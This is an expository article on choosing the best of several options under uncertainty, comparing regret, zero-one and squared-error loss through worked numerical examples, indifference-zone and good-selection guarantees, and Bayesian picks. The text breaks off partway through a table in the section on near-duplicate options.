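# Regret, Zero-One and Squared-Error Loss in Choosing the Best Option

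## The selection problem and three ways to score a choice

A selection problem arises when someone must pick the best of several options without knowing how good any of them is. A farmer wants the fertiliser with the highest average yield, a hospital wants the drug with the highest success rate, and an engineer comparing factory layouts in a simulation wants the one with the highest throughput. Each can collect data, but the data are noisy. A mediocre fertiliser may land on good plots and a good one on bad plots, so the option that did best in the trial is not always the best option. Statisticians took up the problem around 1950, and operations researchers, econometricians and computer scientists have worked on versions of it since.

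Comparing methods for making such a pick requires a loss function, a formula that assigns a number to each possible mistake. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option picked, so the worse the pick, the larger the regret. Zero-one loss is 1 for any wrong pick and 0 for a right one. Squared-error loss is the squared distance between an estimate and the truth, so it scores the estimates used to make a pick rather than the pick itself. The choice of loss can change which option an analyst should pick given the same data, how much data to collect, and which options to collect it on.

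### Options, data and rules

The options are numbered 1 to $k$. Option $i$ has an unobserved true value $\theta_i$, its mean payoff, such as the average yield a fertiliser would give over an endless supply of plots. The observed data $x$ are typically one sample mean per option, each equal to the option's true value plus random error.

A decision rule uses data to choose one of $k$ options. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, writes it as a function $\phi$, where $\phi_i(x)$ is the probability of picking option $i$ given data $x$. The most familiar rule picks the option with the highest observed average, so it puts probability 1 on a single option. Allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 adds rules that sometimes choose at random.

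A rule specifies an action for every data set that might have come up, not only the one that did. This idea comes from Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, points out that a rule in Wald's sense can go straight from data to action without drawing any conclusion about the true values, though some rules do make an inference first.

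Statisticians used to treat the comparison of $k$ fertilisers as a problem of inference, and would test the hypothesis that all $k$ true values are equal. Milton and Rizvi say this is often inadequate when the experimenter's goal is to identify the best one. A farmer who learns that the fertilisers are not all the same still has to choose which one to buy.

*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) splits a full procedure into an allocation rule (which option to sample next), a stopping rule (when to stop sampling) and a selection rule (which option to pick at the end). The loss measures the quality of the final pick, but it also affects the other two rules because they exist to improve that pick.

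### The three losses

Write $i$ for the option picked and $\theta$ for the whole list of true values. Regret is

$$L_{\text{regret}}(i, \theta) = \max_j \theta_j - \theta_i .$$

Zero-one loss is

$$L_{01}(i, \theta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta_i = \max_j \theta_j \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so if two options tie for best, picking either one counts as correct. Squared-error loss takes a list of estimates $\hat\theta_1, \dots, \hat\theta_k$ where the other two take a pick:

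$$L_{\text{sq}}(\hat\theta, \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2 .$$

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have true values of 10, 9.9 and 6, and a trial produces estimates of 9.7, 10.1 and 6.5. The estimates are off by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.25, which add up to 0.38.

| Option picked | True value | Regret | Zero-one loss | Squared error of the estimates |
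|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |

Someone who trusts the estimates picks B, whose estimate of 10.1 is the highest. The regret from picking B is 0.1, one fortieth of the regret from picking C, but zero-one loss scores both mistakes the same. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, object to scoring a choice only as right or wrong because this ignores how close the recommended option is to the best one. However, zero-one loss requires only the order of the true values, while regret also requires the distances between them, in units that mean something to the person choosing.

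The squared-error column is the same in every row because the formula does not include the pick. Someone could estimate all three values well and then choose C, and the squared error would still be 0.38. Choosing an option from the estimates requires a separate rule, which is usually to treat the estimates as true and do whatever would then be best. Manski calls this as-if optimization and describes it as a widespread practice in econometrics. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, objected to it as a general principle, arguing that if people treated their best estimates as true, few would buy life insurance for next year, because few estimate that they will die so soon.

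Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, imagine a light-bulb maker who estimates the probability that a bulb outlasts a required period. If the estimate is below 1%, the maker scraps the production. From 1% up to 15%, it sells the bulbs cheaply with a reduced guarantee, and from 15% upward it sells them at the ordinary price. Estimating 14% when the truth is 16% changes the action, but estimating 60% when the truth is 80% does not, even though the squared error is a hundred times larger.

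### From one loss to a verdict on a rule

Nobody can compute these losses in a real problem, because all three formulas contain the unknown true values. Statisticians therefore average the losses, and they can average over more than one thing.

The first approach holds the true values fixed and averages over the data sets that might have come up. The result is the risk of the rule at those true values:

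$$R(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\phi(x), \theta)\big].$$

Under zero-one loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong pick, and one minus the risk is the probability of correct selection. Under regret, the risk is the sum, over the options, of each option's gap to the best times the probability that the rule picks it. Suppose options A, B and C have true values 10, 9.9 and 6, and one rule picks A in 50% of data sets, B in 45% and C in 5%. Its zero-one risk is 0.5 and its regret risk is $0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.245$. A more cautious rule picks A in 40% of data sets, B in 60% and C never. Its zero-one risk is higher, at 0.6, but its regret risk is only 0.06. The first rule is better under zero-one loss and the second is better under regret, only because the first rule picks C in 5% of data sets.

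The second approach holds the data fixed and averages over the true values. This requires a prior distribution, which says how plausible each list of true values was before the trial. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution, and the posterior expected loss of picking option $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(i, \theta) \mid x\big].$$

Suppose the data leave two possibilities: probability 0.6 that the true values are 10, 9.9 and 6, and probability 0.4 that they are 8, 9.9 and 6. Picking B is then wrong with probability 0.6, which is its posterior expected zero-one loss. Its posterior expected regret is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. Squared error scores an estimate instead of a pick, and Keller and colleagues note that the estimate with the lowest posterior expected loss is the posterior mean, the average true value given the data and the prior. Ranking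 the options by their posterior means and taking the top one is a separate step. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Invidious Comparisons*, a study of league tables and similar rankings, describe it as a natural inclination that may be questionable.

Risk has an awkward feature that posterior expected loss lacks: it depends on true values that nobody knows. The rule "always pick A, ignore the data" has zero risk when A is best and a terrible risk when A is worst. To compare whole rules, an analyst has to boil the risk down to one number. One way is to average it over the prior, which gives the Bayes risk. Picking the option with the lowest posterior expected loss for each data set also gives the lowest Bayes risk, so the two Bayesian calculations agree. Someone unwilling to commit to a prior can use the worst-case risk instead:

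$$\sup_{\theta} R(\theta, \phi),$$

the largest risk the rule runs at any true values thought possible. If the true values can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, "always pick A" has a worst-case expected regret of 10, because A might be worth 0 and B worth 10. The rule whose worst-case expected regret is smallest is the minimax-regret rule, the one Joo looks for. In Manski's reading, the maximum regret of an action measures how far from optimal it can be across all the possible states of the world, so the minimax-regret choice stays uniformly closest to optimal.

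The phrase "expected regret" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean an average over data at fixed true values, an average over true values given the data, or an average over both.

### Names for regret

Different fields found the same quantity useful and gave it different names.

| Field | Name of the problem | Word for an option | Word for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early statistics | selecting the best of $k$ populations | population | loss |
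| Operations research | ranking and selection | alternative, system | opportunity cost, linear loss |
| Econometrics | treatment choice, best-population selection | treatment, policy, arm | regret, welfare loss |
| Bandit studies | pure exploration, best-arm identification | arm | simple regret |

Researchers in different fields use each other's terms. The operations researchers Chick and colleagues write "expected opportunity cost" and add that people also call it simple regret. Joo, an econometrician, explains regret as the opportunity cost of not choosing the best arm. In *Review on Ranking and Selection*, Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) match the two criteria common in their field to loss functions, pairing the probability of correct selection with zero-one loss and expected opportunity cost with a loss that is linear in the shortfall.

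The term "loss" in the table is ambiguous. Savage used it for what is now called regret, while Wald had used it for negative income, which here would be $-\theta_i$. The two differ by an amount the decision maker cannot influence. In one of Savage's examples, a person guesses whether the odd coin out of three is a penny or a dime. The person pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny, receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, and pays a penalty of 8 for a wrong guess. The tax and bonus affect income but not regret, because the guess cannot change them. A drought that cuts the yields in the running example from 10, 9.9 and 6 to 3, 2.9 and −1 also leaves every regret unchanged.

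Regret and negative income differ by an amount that is the same for every rule, so someone averaging over a prior can use either. The choice matters a lot for someone guarding against the worst case. With negative income, the droughts dominate the calculation, and Savage thought that confusing it with regret gave the minimax rule its reputation for extreme pessimism.

Savage also disliked the word "regret", finding it "charged with emotion" and liable to suggest that people always find out how much they lost by a mistake. Usually they don't. As a loss function, regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one, so a farmer who buys fertiliser B has a regret of 0.1 whether or not anyone learns that A was slightly better, and whether or not the farmer would mind. Economists and psychologists do study the feeling, and in some models people choose partly to avoid feeling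 it later, but those models are theories of how people behave.

### Regret while sampling

A second confusion comes from bandit studies, which take their name from slot machines. In the classic bandit problem a player tries options one after another and collects a payoff each time, so bad options cost something while the player is still learning. The natural score is cumulative regret, the sum of the shortfalls over all $n$ trials:

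$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\max_j \theta_j - \theta_{I_t}\big),$$

where $I_t$ is the option tried at time $t$. Simple regret is the shortfall of the one option recommended at the end.

A strategy with lower cumulative regret can have higher simple regret. With true values 10, 9.9 and 6, trying each option ten times gives a cumulative regret of $0 + 1 + 40 = 41$, and the simple regret is 0 if the data then lead to A. Trying B thirty times and recommending B gives a cumulative regret of 3 but a simple regret of 0.1. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. The smaller the upper bound a sampling method guarantees on cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives this lower bound as $\exp(-C R_n)$ for some positive constant $C$.

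Which score fits depends on whether poor options do harm while they are being tested. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial in severely ill patients, where every patient on the worse treatment is a real loss, with tests of several skin cream formulas, where a weak formula does no harm during testing and the company cares about the product it finally sells. Selection problems are like the skin cream tests. From here on, "regret" without a qualifier means simple regret.

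### Two starting points

Both ways of scoring a pick date from the early 1950s. Bahadur (1950), in *On a Problem in the Theory of k Populations*, following a suggestion by the statistician Harold Hotelling, scored a selection by

$$W = \max_i m_i - \frac{\sum_i z_i m_i}{\sum_i z_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the true mean of population $i$ and $z_i$ is 1 if the rule selects it and 0 if not. When the rule selects one population, $W$ is the regret. When it selects several, $W$ is the shortfall of their average: 0.05 for A and B together in the running example, and about 1.37 for all three. That second figure explains Bahadur's remark that the customary tests for equal means "are not relevant to the problem". An analyst who runs such a test, fails to find a difference and spreads the choice over everything gives up 1.37 for no benefit. Bahadur proved that, with equal sample sizes and equal variances,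 no rule that treats the populations impartially beats picking the one with the largest sample mean.

Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, was also dissatisfied with tests of equality and asked how many observations an experimenter needs to have a given chance of ranking the means correctly. This criterion, the probability of being right, is zero-one loss in another form, and much of ranking and selection still uses it. The guaranteed probability holds only when the best option leads by at least the smallest difference worth detecting, which the experimenter must specify in advance.

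## What each loss does when options are nearly tied

Bechhofer's guarantee excludes near ties because no fixed amount of data can ensure a right answer there. This problem arises because zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the chosen option is even slightly worse than the best, whereas regret increases gradually with the gap between them.

### Small changes in the true values

Suppose the true values change a little, and none changes by more than $e$. The best true value then also changes by at most $e$. The option that used to be best is still worth at least its old value minus $e$, and no option is worth more than the old maximum plus $e$. The value of the picked option changes by at most $e$ too. Regret is the difference between these two numbers, so it changes by at most $2e$:

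$$\big|L_{\text{regret}}(i, \theta) - L_{\text{regret}}(i, \theta')\big| \le \big|\max_j \theta_j - \max_j \theta'_j\big| + |\theta_i - \theta'_i| \le 2e .$$

Regret is therefore continuous in the true values, and the factor of 2 is the smallest that works. With A, B and C worth 10, 9.9 and 6, the regret from picking B is 0.1. If A drops by 0.05 and B rises by 0.05, both are worth 9.95 and the regret falls to zero. That is a change of 0.1, twice the change in either value.

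Regret is also the largest of the differences $\theta_j - \theta_i$. Each difference is a linear function of the true values, so their maximum is piecewise linear and convex. If a farmer has picked B, regret stays at zero while A is worth less than 9.9, then rises by one unit for every unit that A gains. A constant added to every true value cancels out of every difference, as it did for the drought.

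Because regret is convex in the true values, computing it from posterior means can understate a pick's expected regret but never overstate it. In the earlier example, A was worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and B was worth 9.9 either way. The posterior mean of A is 9.2, so an analyst who treats the posterior means as the true values computes a regret of zero for picking B. The posterior expected regret is 0.06.

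Zero-one loss is discontinuous. If A stays at 10 while B improves from 9.9 to 9.99 and then to 9.9999, the regret from picking B falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, but zero-one loss stays at 1. It drops to 0 only when B reaches 10. An arbitrarily small change in one true value can therefore switch zero-one loss between 0 and 1.

An advantage of zero-one loss is that it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the options in order. Squaring the three true values gives 100, 98.01 and 36. A is still best, so every pick has the same zero-one loss as before. But the regret from picking B goes from 0.1 to 1.99 and the regret from picking C goes from 4 to 64, so C is now about 32 times as bad as B instead of 40 times. This change can reverse a comparison between two rules. If one rule always picks B, and another picks C in 3% of data sets and A otherwise, their expected regrets are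 0.1 and 0.12 on the original scale, but 1.99 and 1.92 after squaring. Only a change of units or of the zero point is sure to preserve comparisons of expected regret, because it multiplies every regret by the same positive number.

Squared error is continuous too, but it is calculated the same way whether or not the options are nearly tied. If the true values are 10 for A and 9.9 for B, estimates of 9.94 and 9.96 have a total squared error of 0.0072 but put the options in the wrong order, while estimates of 10.5 and 9.4 put them in the right order with a total squared error of 0.5.

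### One unknown mean against zero

Averaging over data smooths out some differences between losses, but not this one. The simplest selection problem has one option with an unknown true value $\theta$ and a second option known to be worth exactly 0, such as a new treatment compared with a thoroughly studied standard. An analyst takes $n$ observations of the new treatment, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and normally distributed errors, and adopts it if their average is at least zero. The gap is $|\theta|$, and the probability of a wrong pick is

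$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\theta|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. As the gap shrinks towards zero, this probability climbs towards $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, whatever the sample size. With a million observations there are still true values so close to zero that the analyst might as well toss a coin. (At a gap of exactly zero either pick counts as correct, so the error probability falls to 0 there.)

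Under zero-one loss, every rule that uses a fixed number of observations has a worst-case risk of at least 1/2. To see why, let $p$ be the probability that a rule adopts the new treatment when $\theta = 0$. With normal data, that probability changes continuously with $\theta$, so it is also close to $p$ when $\theta$ is slightly above or below zero. The rule therefore errs with probability close to $1 - p$ when $\theta$ is slightly above zero and close to $p$ when it is slightly below, and one of these is at least 1/2. Collecting more data cannot bring the worst-case risk below 1/2. Bubeck and colleagues had this sort of difficulty in mind when they wrote that a right-or-wrong criterion does not suit distribution-free analysis, which looks for bounds that hold for all payoff distributions in a class at once.

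Expected regret is the gap times the error probability:

$$|\theta| \, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\theta|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right).$$

When the gap is tiny, errors are frequent but cheap. When it is large, errors are expensive but rare. The worst case lies in between, and Chick and colleagues locate it exactly. Measure the gap in standard errors of the sample mean by writing $z = |\theta|\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. Expected regret becomes $(\sigma/\sqrt{n}) \, z\,\Phi(-z)$, and setting the derivative of $z\,\Phi(-z)$ to zero gives

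$$\Phi(-z) = z\,\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The only positive solution is $z \approx 0.752$. Expected regret therefore peaks at a gap of about $0.75\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where the error probability is 0.226 and the expected regret is about $0.17\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

For $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.1 and the numbers are as follows.

| Gap | Error probability | Expected regret |
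|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.496 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.460 | 0.0046 |
| 0.05 | 0.309 | 0.0154 |
| 0.075 | 0.226 | 0.0170 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.0159 |
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.0046 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

Gaps of 0.01 and 0.2 give the same expected regret, although the analyst picks wrongly about twenty times as often at 0.01. Expected regret never exceeds 0.017, so the analyst can guarantee this limit without knowing $\theta$. With 10,000 observations, the maximum expected regret falls to 0.0017 and occurs at a smaller gap, 0.0075. The error probability there is still 0.226, because that gap shrinks in proportion to the standard error.

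The same curve applies to two options with unknown values, since only their difference matters. Chick and colleagues replace $\sigma^2/n$ with the variance of the difference between the two sample means. If each option gets 100 observations with standard deviation 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.141, and expected regret peaks at 0.024 when the gap is 0.106.

### The indifference zone

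Users of zero-one loss have needed a way to handle near ties, and one is Bechhofer's margin, $\delta$. It splits the possible lists of true values into a preference zone, where the best option leads every other by at least $\delta$, and an indifference zone, where its lead is smaller. A procedure meets Bechhofer's standard if it picks the best option with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ everywhere in the preference zone, for a chosen small $\alpha$. In the example with one unknown mean and $n = 100$, the error probability is at most 0.023 once the gap reaches 0.2, so with a margin of 0.2 the probability of picking the best option is at least about 97.7% throughout the preference zone.

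Bechhofer's condition guarantees nothing below that margin, which is the main complaint of Eckman and Henderson (2018) in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*. A procedure that satisfies the condition might perform badly in the indifference zone, or might never stop sampling. Eckman and Henderson also think that most real problems fall inside the zone, especially those with many options. An engineer who searches for good factory layouts and then compares the finalists will usually be comparing layouts of similar quality, since the search was supposed to find good ones. The engineer can't check whether the problem is in the zone without knowing the true values.

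Eckman and Henderson's *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (2018) adds a 1986 criticism by Parnes and Srinivasan. They argued that the guarantee is useful only if the analyst is almost sure beforehand that the best option has a clear lead, or expects that without one the shortfall will rarely be unacceptably large. An analyst who is almost sure beforehand has something like a prior distribution, and one who worries about the size of the shortfall cares about regret. Eckman and Henderson conclude that a Bayesian procedure may suit such an analyst better.

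The margin $\delta$ determines which problems Bechhofer's guarantee covers, although textbooks present it as the smallest difference worth detecting. Someone who would happily accept an option 0.5 short of the best may still set $\delta$ to 0.1, to be more confident that the real problem lies in the preference zone. The procedure then takes many samples to detect differences that this person does not care about.

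A procedure that can find the best option when every rival is at least $\delta$ worse may still fail to find a good one when several are good. Eckman and Henderson built such a procedure. It takes somewhat more observations than Bechhofer's method requires and compares the two highest sample means. If the highest leads clearly, the procedure picks that option. If the two are close, it picks at random from the *other* options. The top two are rarely close in the preference zone, so the guarantee holds there.

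Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9.9 and 6, the margin is 1, the confidence level is 95% and the error standard deviation is 1. One version of the procedure takes 18 observations per option and requires a lead of a third of a unit. The sample means of A and B differ by less than that about two times in three, and the procedure then picks C, at a regret of 4. The example needs at least three options, because when a problem with only two lies in the indifference zone, both are within the margin and either pick is acceptable.

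Nobody would use such a procedure, and the rule that picks the largest sample mean doesn't have the problem, provided the analyst takes a fixed number of observations per option and the distribution of the random errors doesn't depend on the true values. To see why, suppose we take any list of true values and lower every other option that is within $\delta$ of the best until it is exactly $\delta$ short. The new list lies in the preference zone, so the best option has the largest sample mean with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Suppose we then restore the original values and keep the same random errors. Whenever the best option had the largest sample mean under the lowered values, it still beats every option that is $\delta$ or more short, because neither its value nor theirs has changed. So with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the rule picks the best option or one within $\delta$ of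 it. Eckman and Henderson describe comparisons of this kind as a general way of extending Bechhofer's guarantee, and researchers have extended it for many standard procedures.

### Good selection

Eckman and Henderson would rather set the acceptable shortfall as the goal from the start. Let $D$ be the option that a procedure picks. The guarantee they prefer is

$$P_\theta\big(\theta_D > \max_j \theta_j - \delta\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

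so the probability of good selection has to be high for every list of true values, including those with ties. Here $\delta$ really is the decision maker's tolerance. The condition is stronger than Bechhofer's, because in the preference zone the best option is the only one within $\delta$ of the best. It is weaker than asking for the best option every time. That last demand is not quite impossible if the sample size can grow without limit: a 2016 procedure by Fan and colleagues delivers it whenever there is a unique best option. But separating two nearly equal options can take an enormous number of observations.

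There are practical reasons not to insist on finding the exact best option when the top options are nearly tied. A simulation only approximates a factory, so the layout that is slightly better in the simulation may not be better on the factory floor, and the engineer may have other reasons to prefer the runner-up. In *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) note that in tests of new website designs, resolving a near tie takes a very large number of samples and improves quality only slightly.

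Bandit researchers call an option within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best "ε-good", and a procedure that finds one with a stated confidence "probably approximately correct". *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) treats this as a question with several right answers, where an answer is wrong only if another option's true value exceeds its own by more than $\varepsilon$. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.5 makes both A and B right answers. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2023), in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond*, show that verifying that an option is ε-good is as hard as verifying that it is the best after adding $\varepsilon$ to its value. Showing that A is good enough is therefore easier than showing that it is the best, because it means detecting a lead over B of 0.6 instead of 0.1.

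Some researchers define a good option by its rank, for example as one of the top ten, an approach known as ordinal optimization. Like zero-one loss, this definition doesn't depend on the units of the payoff, but a high-ranked option may still be much worse than the best. If the true values were 10, 6 and 5.9, the second-best option would be 4 below the best. For this reason, Eckman and Henderson prefer a tolerance in the units of the payoff, although it must then be rescaled whenever the payoff is.

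Good selection is still scored as right or wrong. With a tolerance of 0.1, picking an option 0.099 short of the best has loss 0, and picking one 0.101 short has loss 1. Ranking-and-selection researchers disagree on how to classify an option exactly $\delta$ short. Eckman and Henderson count it as bad, so that good and correct selection coincide throughout the preference zone. The jump in loss matters much less here than at a tie, because it happens at a gap that can be detected from data. In the problem with one unknown mean, the probability of a bad pick is at most $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma)$. This bound is 0.159 for $n = 100$ and a tolerance of 0.1, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows, whereas the probability of an incorrect pick can be close to 1/2 for any $n$.

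The more serious weakness is that the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the other picks can be. If a procedure makes a good selection 95% of the time, the other 5% could be options that fall short of the best by 1 or by 1,000. Eckman and Henderson acknowledge this and leave open whether a sensible procedure would pick slightly bad options more often than terrible ones. They liken that expectation to the old hope that procedures with Bechhofer's guarantee behave well in the indifference zone.

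Regret needs neither repair because it already accounts for the size of the difference between options. For this reason, when Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005) tested many sampling procedures in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*, they built versions with a tolerance for the procedures based on correct selection but not for those based on regret. But expected regret can be hard to interpret, according to Eckman and Henderson. "Within half a unit of the best, 95% of the time" is easier to explain to a manager than "0.06 units short on average".

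### Two identities

Expected regret and the probability of good selection are closely related. The regret $r$ of a pick is the length of the interval from 0 to $r$, so it equals the integral over all tolerances $\varepsilon$ of a function that is 1 when $r > \varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^\infty P(r > \varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon ,$$

which Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, use to study regret. The quantity inside the integral is one minus the probability of good selection at tolerance $\varepsilon$. (Whether an option exactly $\varepsilon$ short counts as good makes no difference to the integral.)

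The rule in the running example picks A in 50% of data sets, B in 45% and C in 5%. Its probability of a bad pick is 0.5 for tolerances below 0.1, 0.05 from 0.1 up to 4, and zero from 4 onwards. The area under this step function is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 3.9 \times 0.05 = 0.245$, the expected regret computed earlier. Zero-one risk is the height of the curve at a tolerance of zero, a good-selection guarantee limits its height at one chosen tolerance, and expected regret is the whole area under it.

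Zhao and colleagues applied the identity to sequential halving, a method that samples all surviving options equally, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. The method has no tolerance setting. They bounded its probability of a bad pick for every tolerance at once, since a bound at a single tolerance would not have been enough, and integrated the result to bound its expected regret.

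Going the other way, the curve never rises as the tolerance grows, so the area under it is at least $\delta$ times its height at $\delta$. That gives a lower bound on the probability of good selection:

$$P(r < \delta) \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\delta} .$$

Eckman and Henderson call this bound quite loose. For the rule above and a tolerance of 1, it guarantees a good selection at least 75.5% of the time, while the true figure is 95%. The bound guarantees 95% only if the procedure's expected regret is at most 0.05 times the tolerance. It is exact only for a procedure that picks the best option 95% of the time and an option exactly $\delta$ short the other 5%.

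The other identity starts from expected regret as the sum of each option's gap times the probability of picking it. If there is a unique best option, every wrong pick costs at least the smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$ and at most the largest gap $\Delta_{\max}$, so

$$\Delta_{\min} \, P(\text{wrong pick}) \le \mathbb{E}[r] \le \Delta_{\max} \, P(\text{wrong pick}) .$$

With two options, the smallest and largest gaps are the same, so both inequalities become equalities. This is how the curve for one unknown mean arose. In the running example the gaps are 0.1 and 4, so a rule that errs half the time can have an expected regret anywhere from 0.05 to 2.

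Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, assume payoffs between 0 and 1. No gap can then exceed 1, so expected regret is at most the error probability. They conclude that the two behave similarly and that it does no harm to focus on the error probability. *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2022) notes that this relation breaks down if gaps can be arbitrarily large. If C were worth −1,000 instead of 6, the rule that picks it 5% of the time would still err in half of all data sets, but its expected regret would be about 50.

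The conclusion also depends on holding the true values fixed while the sample grows. The gaps are then constants, so the error probability and the expected regret shrink at the same exponential rate. *Asymptotically Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification with Variance-Dependent Bounds* (2023) contrasts this with the worst case over all true values, where the gaps that give the largest expected regret shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a total of $T$ observations. In the problem with one unknown mean, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 observations cuts the worst expected regret by a factor of ten, while the error probability at the gap with the largest regret doesn't change.

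## Which option each loss picks from the same data

Two losses can shrink at the same rate as data accumulate and still lead to different choices from the same data. An analyst picks the option with the lowest posterior expected loss, and under each loss that choice depends on a different feature of the posterior distribution.

### The three Bayes picks

The posterior expected regret of picking option $i$ splits into two terms:

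$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \theta_j - \theta_i \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \theta_j \mid x\big] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_i \mid x].$$

The first term is the average value of the best option, whichever that is. It may be hard to calculate, but it is the same for every pick, so it does not affect the choice. The second term is the posterior mean of the option picked. The option with the highest posterior mean therefore has the lowest expected regret, whatever the shape of the posterior and however strongly the true values are correlated.

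The same cancellation works when someone picks several options at once. If a farmer buys three fertilisers, the regret is the total value of the best three minus the total value of the three bought, and only the second total depends on the purchase. Picking the options with the largest posterior means therefore minimises the posterior expected regret of the whole set, a fact that *A Simple and General Approach to top-$k$ Selection* (2026) relies on.

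Under zero-one loss, the posterior expected loss of picking option $i$ is one minus the posterior probability that $i$ is the best, so the analyst picks the option with the highest probability of being best. If the posteriors of the options are independent, with densities $f_i$ and cumulative distribution functions $F_i$, that probability is

$$P(i \text{ is best} \mid x) = \int f_i(v) \prod_{j \ne i} F_j(v) \, dv .$$

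For each value $v$ that option $i$ might have, the product is the chance that every rival falls below $v$. *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control* (Peng, Chong and colleagues, 2017) derives both the zero-one and regret picks, and points out that the zero-one pick depends on the entire posterior distributions, not only their means. Widening one option's posterior without moving its mean can change the zero-one pick but not the regret pick.

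For squared error, write $m_i$ for the posterior mean of option $i$. An estimate $a$ of its true value has posterior expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - \theta_i)^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i \mid x) + (a - m_i)^2 .$$

Under squared-error loss, the posterior mean is the best estimate because it leaves only the posterior variance, which the analyst cannot change after seeing the data. Picking the option with the largest posterior mean also minimizes expected regret. Under absolute-error loss, the best estimate is the posterior median, and the option with the largest median can be a different one.

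### Two options with a skewed difference

Suppose a farmer knows that fertiliser A has a true value of 10. Fertiliser B is new and may not work at all in the local soil, so the posterior distribution gives a probability of 0.6 that its true value is 11 and 0.4 that it is 0.

| Option | Posterior mean | Probability of being best | Posterior expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
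| B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 4 |

Choosing B over A gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4, so zero-one loss picks B and regret picks A. Squared error gives estimates of 10 for A and 6.6 for B, which lead to A, but the posterior medians are 10 for A and 11 for B, which lead to B.

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 describe the farmer's uncertainty about B's true value, which is fixed. If B instead yielded 11 on 60% of plots and nothing on the others, and the farmer knew this, its true value would be 6.6 for certain and every loss would favour A.

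With two options, both choices depend only on the difference $\theta_B - \theta_A$. Zero-one loss picks B if the difference is more likely to be positive than negative, so that its median is positive. Regret picks B if the mean of the difference is positive. In the example, the difference is 1 or −10, with a median of 1 and a mean of −3.4, so zero-one loss picks B and regret picks A. The two losses agree when the difference has a symmetric distribution, because its mean and median are then equal. Independent normal posteriors produce a symmetric difference. So do independent skewed posteriors that have the same shape and differ only by a shift, because the skewness cancels.

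The posterior distribution of the difference between two options can easily be skewed when successes are rare. Suppose doctors know that a standard drug works for 8% of patients, and a new drug has had no successes in nine patients. With a uniform prior on the new drug's success rate, the posterior mean is $1/11$, or about 9.1%. The probability that the rate exceeds 8% is $0.92^{10}$, or about 0.43, so zero-one loss picks the standard drug. Regret picks the new drug, because its expected regret is 2.5 successes per hundred patients, compared with 3.6 for the standard drug.

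Many doctors would find the second recommendation absurd after nine failures, but they should object to the uniform prior, which makes a success rate of 90% as plausible beforehand as one of 5%. The example still shows a practical weakness of the regret pick. The posterior mean is sensitive to how much probability the prior places on very high success rates, and nine patients are too few to determine this, whereas the probability of being best depends only on how much probability lies above 8%.

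### Near duplicates

With three or more options, the picks can differ even when every posterior is symmetric. Suppose B's posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A and C are nearly identical brands of fertiliser, and the farmer is almost certain that both are worth about 0.2, with one trivially better than the other. B is best if its true value is above 0.2, which has probability 0.42. A and C each have a probability of about 0.29 of being best.

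| Option | Posterior mean | Probability of being best | Posterior expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
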